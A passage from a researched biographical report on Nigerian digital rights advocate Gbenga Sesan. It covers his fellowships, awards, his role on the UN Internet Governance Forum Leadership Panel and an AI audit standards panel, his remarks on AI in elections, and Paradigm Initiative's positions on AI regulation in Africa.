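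The Cyber Stewards Network was more closely connected with PIN's change of direction. The Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group that investigates digital surveillance and censorship, organised the network for researchers and advocates mainly from the global South. The network is absent from Sesan's biography from about 2012 or 2013 but appears in his 2014 entry for Cyber Dialogue, a conference in Toronto. He had therefore joined it before PIN began work on its digital rights bill in 2015. His membership helps to date his interest in surveillance and censorship, though it does not prove that the network prompted the bill.

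Sesan held a fellowship at Stanford's Digital Civil Society Lab in the 2019–20 and 2020–21 academic years. It was non-resident, so he could stay in his job at PIN. His project was Ayeta, a toolkit for African digital rights activists whose work might put them in danger. According to Stanford's profile of him, the toolkit would draw partly on six years of PIN workshops and include an introduction to digital rights, security advice, case studies and explanations of key terms. If activists wanted them, it would also include model press releases and coalition statements to use when something went wrong.

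Sesan planned to consult activists early in 2020, publish a first version of the toolkit that September and revise it every April. The pandemic made the project more urgent, and the fellows, who could only meet online, found it easier to talk despite distance and protocol. The profile confirms that PIN developed the toolkit but does not cover how many activists used it or whether it protected them.

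The Stanford fellowship ended in 2021, but some undated biographies still present it as current, including those from the African Leadership Institute and the African School on Internet Governance. The Cyber Dialogue entry likewise listed the eLeaders and broadband committees as current in 2014, although his membership of the first had ended in 2012 and the second had reported in 2013.

### Boards and advisory networks

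In 2017 PIN joined the Global Network Initiative, which works on free expression and privacy. Bourassa, in *Toward a More Global GNI Membership*, traces the membership to a fellowship programme run by the media development organisation Internews. Sesan does not appear in the initiative's *Board of Directors (2017–2020)*, even among the alternates. Thobekile Matimbe, a senior manager at PIN, joined the board in June 2024, and the initiative's *Board of Directors* lists her as PIN's representative.

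In 2018 he joined the advisory network of the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes internet freedom (ITWeb, *Paradigm Initiative's Sesan appointed to Freedom Online Coalition*, 2018). This was not a board seat either. The European Forum Alpbach lists the appointment alongside ordinary memberships of the Nigeria Computer Society, the Nigerian Internet Registration Association and the Internet Society. His later posts on the IGF Leadership Panel, an AI audit panel and a Nigerian standards committee are also advisory or technical.

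### Awards and lists

The Internet Governance Forum's older biography of Sesan lists 20 awards and fellowships from 2001 to 2012. Many of the early ones honoured him as a promising young Nigerian. Junior Chamber International, for example, named him one of the Ten Outstanding Young Persons in Nigeria in 2003, and he received a National Youth Merit award in 2009. His old school in Idoani gave him an alumni award in 2008.

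In 2012 the American broadcaster CNN named him among ten African technology voices to follow on Twitter. The older biography shortens this to "Top 10 Leading African Tech Voices", which makes a list of recommended accounts sound like a ranking of the whole field. That same year, the business publication Ventures Africa included him in its 40 African Legends Under 40. Editors chose the names on both lists.

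The Schwab Foundation, a sister organisation of the World Economic Forum, named him a Social Entrepreneur of the Year in 2014. Its profile of PIN covers digital rights as well as training, but it also mentions the Senate's 2018 vote on the digital rights bill. The profile was therefore written or updated after the award, and is weak evidence of why the foundation chose him.

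## What does he do in internet and AI governance, and what has he said about AI?

Since 2022 Sesan has worked on internet and AI governance through a UN advisory panel, a scientific panel on AI audits and a Nigerian standards committee, none of which can make law. He has said fairly little about AI under his own name, though PIN has published much more on the subject.

### The IGF Leadership Panel

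UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed Sesan to the first Leadership Panel of the Internet Governance Forum in August 2022. According to UN News' *UN chief appoints inaugural Internet Governance Forum Leadership Panel* (2022), Guterres chose ten people from government, business, civil society and the technical community after an open call for nominations. Vint Cerf, who helped design the protocols for exchanging data over the internet, became chair, and the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa became vice-chair. Five officials also sat on the panel because of their posts, including representatives of the countries that host the forum. Sesan is the only member the forum lists under civil society.

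The panel's job is to advise on the forum's strategy, promote its results, help raise money and carry ideas between the forum and other institutions, according to slides it presented to ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names and addresses. The larger Multistakeholder Advisory Group (MAG) plans the yearly meeting, and governments hold about 40 percent of its seats, according to a 2025 guide by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL). Neither group can make decisions that bind governments or companies.

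The panel's best-known product is "The Internet We Want", a framework of five goals for an internet that is whole and open, universal and inclusive, free-flowing and trustworthy, safe and secure, and respectful of rights. Sesan presented two of the goals at the forum's meeting in Riyadh in December 2024, and the session's captions are in the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2024* (2024). On inclusion, he said that a third of the world still had no access and that shutdowns cut off some people who did. On safety, he asked countries to update old laws, teach people safer habits online and cooperate across borders against cybercrime.

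The captions give two figures for the number of people without access, first more than 2.5 billion and then 2.17 billion. The captions may contain transcription errors, so neither figure is reliable evidence of what he said. The framework also lacked a way to measure progress. Lise Fuhr, another panel member, said the panel still wanted to develop one with the forum's participants.

Sesan's clearest personal contribution was to the debate over the forum's future. The UN General Assembly had extended the IGF's mandate for ten years in 2015, so governments had to decide in 2025 whether to continue it. In Riyadh, Sesan said the forum had earned a permanent place in the UN calendar, not just another five years. He thought it was probably the best place to monitor the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that UN members had adopted in September 2024. Fuhr credited him with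 raising the question of the forum's duration in the panel's discussions that day. He also co-moderated a main session on the forum's future, according to *Main Session 4* (2024), a report by the online digital policy observatory Digital Watch.

The panel took the same position in February 2025, agreeing that the IGF should get funding from the regular UN budget and should not depend on periodic extensions (Internet Governance Forum, 2025). The General Assembly made the forum permanent that December. Many others had also asked for this, so it is hard to tell how much the panel influenced the decision.

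#### Has his term ended?

Sesan's time on the panel has probably ended. His first appointment was for two years and covered the 2022 and 2023 meetings. The panel then continued and approved a work plan for 2024 (Internet Governance Forum, 2024), but before the Riyadh meeting its members were already setting priorities "until the End of Leadership Panel Mandate", according to another Internet Governance Forum record. A second term would have covered the 2024 and 2025 meetings and, even if it ran for two full years from August 2024, would have expired in August 2026.

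The forum's website still listed him in July 2026, but the list was out of date. It named Carol Roach as chair of the MAG, although Jennifer Chung had replaced her (Internet Governance Forum, 2026). It also included representatives of Japan, Saudi Arabia and Norway, the previous, current and next hosts in 2024, but not Kenya, the host for 2026. These dates are indirect evidence, and a further extension is possible, but it is safer to call him a former or possibly former member.

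The panel's last large publication was the Internet Governance Forum's *Leadership Panel 2025 Report to the United Nations Secretary General* (2025), which covered the history of internet governance, emerging problems and the forum's role.

#### A forum without binding power

Critics of the IGF complain that its discussions rarely lead to decisions. Participants in a Riyadh workshop wanted the forum to produce concrete outcomes and recommendations, according to Digital Watch's *WS #206 Evolving the IGF* (2024). Some panel members shared the concern. Lan Xue, a Chinese professor of public policy, argued in June 2025 that the forum had to turn its debates into material governments could use. Digital Watch's *IGF Leadership Panel Event* (2025) lists proposals from that session, including policy briefs of five to eight pages, a public record of voluntary commitments, and staff to adapt the forum's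 results for bodies such as the G20. Sesan did not speak at the session.

Bertrand de la Chapelle, who runs a policy network on internet jurisdiction, warned at the same session against bringing the IGF too close to normal UN procedures, which he thought would destroy much of its value. He wanted it to remain a place for experiments. Roach had said in Riyadh that participants there told her they felt freer to ask questions than at ordinary UN meetings. A representative of the UN Development Programme said the forum helped the agency find ideas and expertise for its work in 170 countries.

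Sesan defended the forum partly as a place to learn. The night before the Riyadh session, he had dinner with young Africans, including doctors and engineers, who had first studied the subject at the African School on Internet Governance. He had entered the field through the WSIS youth caucus without such training, and he thought newcomers now had a better route.

De la Chapelle's defence is persuasive on binding power. Governments are unlikely to let companies and campaigners share control over rules that bind states, so a forum with that power would probably exclude many of the people who make the IGF useful. But the IGF could still do more to find out whether anyone acts on its discussions. Official approval does not guarantee action either, as Nigeria's broadband plan showed.

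### Standards for AI audits

The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE) lists Sesan as a member of its panel on standards for AI audits, which examine an AI system's risks and benefits against stated criteria. IPIE is a Swiss-based scientific organisation that assesses threats such as disinformation and algorithmic manipulation. The audit panel had 16 members from computer science, the social sciences and the humanities. Wendy Hui Kyong Chun of Simon Fraser University in Canada led it through nine months of discussion.

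In IPIE's *Recommendations for a Global AI Auditing Framework* (2024), the panel found that existing audits rarely involved independent auditors, provided enough evidence or considered global effects. There was also no common standard, so passing one audit did not show how a developer would have done in another. Chun added that audits often failed to establish whether companies had delivered the benefits they promised. She compared letting AI companies audit themselves to letting oil and tobacco companies check their own compliance.

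IPIE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the press release that launched the framework that December, sets out four requirements:

- Auditors must be independent and able to judge social and environmental risks as well as technical ones.
- They must have full access to the model, its data and information about its risks.
- They must consider different cultures and environments, especially in the global South, and the whole supply chain, from mining rare earths in Africa to developing models in Asia.
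- They must publish their findings and recommendations so that affected communities can take part in what happens next.

Suppose a government used AI to decide who should receive welfare payments. A narrow audit might check whether the software met its written specification. An audit under IPIE's framework would also check whether the software wrongly rejected people who spoke a minority language, whether the promised savings were real, and what harm its production had done to workers and the environment elsewhere. Rejected applicants could then read the results.

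Full access is the framework's most useful requirement and the hardest to meet. An auditor who sees only what a company chooses to show can miss the most serious problems, but companies have commercial reasons to refuse full access, and IPIE cannot compel them to give it. The framework's breadth also makes audits difficult. Few auditors know enough about both machine learning and mining, so a full audit would need a large team and someone to pay for it without compromising its independence.

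The panel appears to have finished its work. IPIE published the full report, *Towards A Global AI Auditing Framework*, in February 2025, and its summary describes the panel's membership in the past tense. IPIE meant the framework for governments, AI developers, civil society groups, researchers and lawyers, but no government or company is known to have adopted it.

Sesan's contribution is also unclear. IPIE sought expertise on the relationship between civil society, human rights and AI, which fits his background. But the recommendations are collective, and the press release quotes Chun and another member, Alondra Nelson, rather than him.

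### The Nigerian standards committee

In September 2025 the Standards Organisation of Nigeria, a government body that prepares national standards and certifies products, announced that Sesan would chair its committee on digitally delivered services. Techeconomy's *‘Gbenga Sesan Gets New Appointment* (2025) reports that he won an election for the post and represents PIN, which nominated him. His term lasts three years, and the organisation can renew it for another three.

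The body's full title is the National Mirror/Technical Committee on Digitally Delivered Services. A mirror committee is a country's counterpart to an international standards committee. When the international committee circulates a draft, the national members study it, agree on comments and advise their standards organisation how to vote. They can also recommend that their country adopt the finished standard, with changes if local conditions require them. Companies and campaigners without a seat at the international meeting can therefore influence its result.

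Sesan is to lead the members towards consensus on Nigerian standards and on common standards for West Africa and Africa as a whole. The announcement also mentions an International Organization for Standardization committee on sustainability in buildings, cities and communities. That is an odd match for digital services, and the wording may have come from another committee's appointment letter. Media Rights Agenda's *Paradigm Initiative Executive Director Elected to Steer National Standards Committee* repeats the reference, but both accounts rely on the same letter, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

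A chair who needs consensus cannot impose a standard, and companies can usually ignore a finished one unless a law, regulator or contract requires it. Neither account of the election mentions any standards the committee has produced. The committee does not focus specifically on AI, although many digital services now use it.

### His own statements on AI

Sesan's most detailed recent comments on AI concern elections. He spoke in March 2026 at an Open Data Day event organised by the Open Knowledge Foundation and BudgIT, a Nigerian group that tracks public spending. According to Nigeria Info's *AI Could Shape Future Elections and Spread Misinformation* (2026), he said AI systems can infer people's preferences from their social media posts, searches and location, which lets political groups send each voter messages chosen to appeal to them. He also warned about deepfakes, AI-generated recordings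 that make politicians appear to say things they never said, and about the automated accounts and organised trolls that spread them.

He asked governments and civil society to develop clear rules for AI, particularly during elections, and urged citizens to learn to recognise manipulated content. The report does not explain what those rules should forbid or who should enforce them. Those details matter because Nigerian officials have used a loosely worded cybercrime law against journalists. They could use a broad ban on false AI content in the same way, while a rule requiring campaigns to label synthetic videos would carry less risk.

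At the Riyadh forum in December 2024, several of his colleagues on the Leadership Panel brought up AI, but he concentrated on access and safety. The closest he came to discussing AI was a general remark about technology law, that a country with a law from 2011 might want to look at it again in 2024.

Earlier, apparently also in 2024, he attended a meeting in Abuja on Nigeria's AI strategy. He wanted government, business and civil society to work together so that Nigeria would use AI to improve its economy, not just discuss it. Leadership's *AI* quotes his complaint that Nigeria had set up a centre for AI and robotics years before without realising its full potential. "We need concrete implementation," he said. He also called for open dialogue at a time when officials were treating protesters as criminals.

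He has personally said little about other important questions. He has often argued for connecting more Africans to the internet, but in these statements he does not say how much influence African countries should have over the development of AI. His warning about voter targeting touches on personal data collection, but not on AI surveillance by police or intelligence agencies. At an earlier Leadership Panel session, he said that human rights apply both online and offline, according to Digital Watch's *Leadership Panel The Internet We Want*. That principle would cover surveillance, but it is not a proposal for regulating it. He does not discuss extreme risks, such as people losing control of highly capable AI systems, in any of his statements, but this is not evidence that he dismisses them.

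### Paradigm Initiative's positions

PIN has said much more about AI as an organisation. Its AI work goes back at least to 2021, when it mapped the public, private and regional bodies that regulated, used or built AI in Nigeria. A 2022 brief on Kenya examined AI in farming, health, education and finance, the risks to human rights and what the government could do about them. In 2025 PIN compared AI laws and policies in Kenya, Rwanda, South Sudan, Tanzania, Uganda, Mauritius and Zambia.

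PIN wants national AI strategies to start from human rights, so that governments consider privacy, discrimination and people's ability to challenge a decision before they introduce a system. PIN's Digital Rights and Freedom Bill took a similar approach to the internet. A 2025 brief on Côte d'Ivoire called for it to build the African Union's AI strategy into its own and to develop practical tools for carrying it out. In Zimbabwe, PIN asked the government to involve the public more widely in decisions about AI.

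About 16 African countries have a national AI strategy, according to Paradigm Initiative, which would be fewer than a third of the continent's 54. The organization bases its findings on 27 country assessments from its yearly Londa reports, but the 2025 edition covered 29 countries, so it may have used an earlier edition. If it counted strategies only in the countries it assessed, the true total could be higher. The count also doesn't measure the quality of the strategies. Egypt has one but still allows indefinite surveillance.

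PIN has also taken its position to international bodies. It answered a call from the UN human rights office for evidence on AI and the human rights duties of businesses. In 2024 it joined a group of experts who commented on a draft study of AI and robotics by the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights. It also made oral and written submissions on AI, privacy and data justice to the 20-year review of WSIS. These submissions alone don't show whether the institutions changed their texts in response. In Nigeria, PIN says a government white paper on online harms reflects its expertise.

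The organisation also runs Digital Rights Academies, which teach journalists, lawyers and teachers about AI in their work, and co-hosts a yearly forum on AI for lawyers and policymakers in East Africa.

#### Should rights come first?

Some African policymakers and companies worry that strict rules will arrive before the benefits. At the IGF's 2025 meeting, Ambassador Bitange Ndemo of Kenya argued that governments should show people the value of data before introducing complex regulation. Kojo Boakye of Meta warned against over-regulation and said it was difficult to work under different data laws in each country, according to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #56 Shaping Africas Digital Future a Forum on Data Governance*. They were discussing data rather than AI specifically, but the same laws apply to AI developers who use personal data.

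At a discussion reported by KICTANet, a Kenyan technology policy network, Angela Minayo cautioned East African governments against rushing to regulate AI before they understood it, or copying European rules that did not suit the region. She still wanted rights to guide the law. Because she regards innovation as a form of free expression, she argued that any restriction on it should have a legitimate aim and be necessary and proportionate.

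Supporters of stronger rules reply that governments are already using AI in ways that threaten people's rights. At the same IGF session as Ndemo and Boakye, Wairagala Wakabi of the African technology policy centre CIPESA called for privacy protection, independent oversight and attention to marginalised groups. Civil society organisations also sought stronger regulation at a meeting before the African Commission's October 2025 session, according to ISHR's *NGO Forum* (2025). A study by the Institute of Development Studies and the African Digital Rights Network, cited in Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026), found that 11 African governments had spent more than $2 billion on AI surveillance systems.

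Despite their opposing slogans, the two sides agree on some points. Boakye wanted African countries to align their data rules through an African Union framework, and PIN wants Côte d'Ivoire to follow the union's AI strategy. Sesan stressed economic use in Abuja, and had argued years earlier that vague internet laws discourage investment. The case for waiting is strongest when a rule would burden small companies with paperwork for low-risk products, and much weaker for state surveillance, where governments have already bought the systems. Requiring the police to get a court order before using facial recognition would protect people without adding to the costs of a start-up that makes farming software.
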